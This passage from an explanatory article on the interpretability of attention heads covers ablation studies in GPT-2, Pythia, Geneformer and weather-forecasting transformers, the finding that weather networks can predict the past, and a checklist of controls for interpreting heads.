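| Language model | Heads in the model | Five clearest heads | Whole group | Random heads, same number as the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2-medium | 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
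| GPT-2-large | 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

Removing the five clearest heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain. Wang treats the highest figure, for GPT-Neo, as a caveat because removing random groups did so much damage in that model. The next highest is 60.8%. The groups are large, up to 443 heads in Pythia-2.8B, so they don't pinpoint the mechanism either.

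The best evidence that heads share work comes from GPT-2, where the group has 25 heads besides the five. Removing one of these, which attends to the previous token, destroyed 1.9% of the gain. Removing the other 24 destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%, far more than the two separate effects combined, so testing heads one at a time would have missed most of the effect.

A humidity head in a weather model could have similar backups, so a weak ablation result doesn't prove that its attention map is misleading. The next step would be to remove heads in pairs and compare the results with those for random pairs from the same layers. The 128-head version of AIFS has 8,128 pairs, and running a six-hour forecast for each on 100 dates would take about nine days at one second per step.

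Kendiukhov ranked the 324 heads of Geneformer, one of the two cell biology models studied, by how well their attention matched known gene regulation. Removing the 5, 10, 20 or 50 top-ranked heads caused no significant drop from the baseline score of 0.704, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes in the abstract that removing "regulatory" heads "produces no degradation", and describes them in the paper as less important than random heads.

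The effects are small, though, and the least aligned heads were even more dispensable, since removing the bottom five raised the score to 0.706. The best-aligned heads were dispensable only for this score. Removing them changed the model's raw outputs 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads.

Some of the removals may also have been unable to affect the score. The baseline of 0.704 is the score for attention in layer 13. If Kendiukhov also computed the scores after removal from that layer, removing heads in later layers could not have changed them. This would explain why removing every head in layer 14 left the score exactly at baseline. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control, meaning a case where the right answer is known and the method finds it. For weather heads, a small transformer trained only to move a tracer with a known wind could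 provide one. If the ablation test can't find the heads that move the tracer in that model, a negative result in Aurora would mean little.

### Skill without the supposed physics

The convection experiment by Chen and colleagues showed that a network can forecast well without the right physics. In August, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, gave another reason not to infer physics from forecast skill. They trained networks to predict yesterday's weather from today's by reversing the input and output in the training data. A transformer based on Pangu-Weather and trained on ERA5 made useful forecasts of the 500 hPa height for 9.1 days ahead. Its reversed twin was useful for 6.5 days into the past. (They count a prediction as useful while its departures from the average correlate with the real ones at 0.6 or more.)

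Running a physical model backwards for days should fail because friction and mixing destroy small differences. In simple heat diffusion, a ripple in temperature with wavenumber $k$ shrinks by the factor $e^{-\kappa k^2 t}$ over time $t$, where $\kappa$ sets the speed of diffusion. Going backwards multiplies it by $e^{+\kappa k^2 t}$. If a ripple has shrunk to a hundredth of its size, recovering it multiplies any error at that scale by 100, and the factor over the same period is 100 million for a ripple half as long.

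The networks also lacked the butterfly effect in its strict sense. In the real atmosphere, very small errors start at small scales, grow quickly and spread to larger ones, so each further reduction in the initial error extends the useful forecast by less. In the networks, errors grew at about the same rate whatever their initial size. The networks are still chaotic, but when the initial error is tiny, their forecasts diverge much more slowly than the real atmosphere would.

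Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the forecast skill, the backward skill and the missing butterfly effect to coarse-grained training data, which leaves out small scales, fast changes and some variables. A network trained on such data can learn the average influence of small-scale processes on large ones without learning how errors grow through them. The team tested this in the Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, using networks with the same design and training objective. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals behaved like the weather models. When networks were trained on both sets of variables at the shortest interval, errors grew explosively, backward predictions failed, and forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

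The same trade-off appears in the official Pangu-Weather models, which have different time steps. As the step shrank from 24 hours to one, error growth became more like the butterfly effect, and the length of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. The time step may not be the only cause, because the one-hour model needs 48 steps to reach two days and may accumulate more of its own errors. That model also produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains. The Lorenz experiments help with this uncertainty, since networks trained only on the slow variables mostly kept their weather-model behaviour even with the shortest step.

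The study didn't examine attention heads, so any conclusion about them is an inference. It doesn't show that the heads are unphysical, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues reject the idea that weather models merely learn the weather as one might learn a video. Advection can be traced backward as well as forward, since air that the wind has carried east can be followed back west. A network could therefore predict the past with heads that handle advection correctly.

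The result is a bigger problem for claims about friction, mixing or small-scale convection. A head might appear to handle convection when it only supplies convection's average effect on a coarse grid over 24 hours. That could still be useful and even physical, but calling it a "convection head" would overstate what it does.

Backward models could also be used to test for transport. A head that attends upwind to forecast humidity should attend downwind to reconstruct yesterday's humidity, because yesterday's air has since moved downwind. The sign of the fitted coefficient $\beta$ in the earlier advection test should therefore flip. Individual heads in two separately trained networks don't correspond, so the test would have to compare the distribution of $\beta$ over all heads in each network. If both networks had mostly upwind heads, the upwind pattern would probably not be transport.

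### A checklist of controls

The cheaper checks come first.

1. Redraw the attention map for the same calendar day in other years, and for a copy of the network with random weights.
2. Compare it with a fixed map, such as average humidity or storm frequency.
3. Choose the head on one set of years and test it on another. Report how many heads, variables and levels the search covered.
4. Judge significance by reshuffling the years and recording the best score among all the heads each time.
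5. Rotate the input by a whole window and by half a window.
6. Plot the attention weights, the vector lengths and the contributions side by side, and mark any token that is bright on every date.
7. Choose a forecast score that the claimed process should affect. Then remove the head alone, together with possible backups, and alongside random heads from the same layers for comparison.
8. Check that each removal changes the network's internal values and could have changed the score. Try the method on a small network with a known mechanism.
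9. If the claim is about transport, repeat the test with a different time step or a network trained to predict the past.
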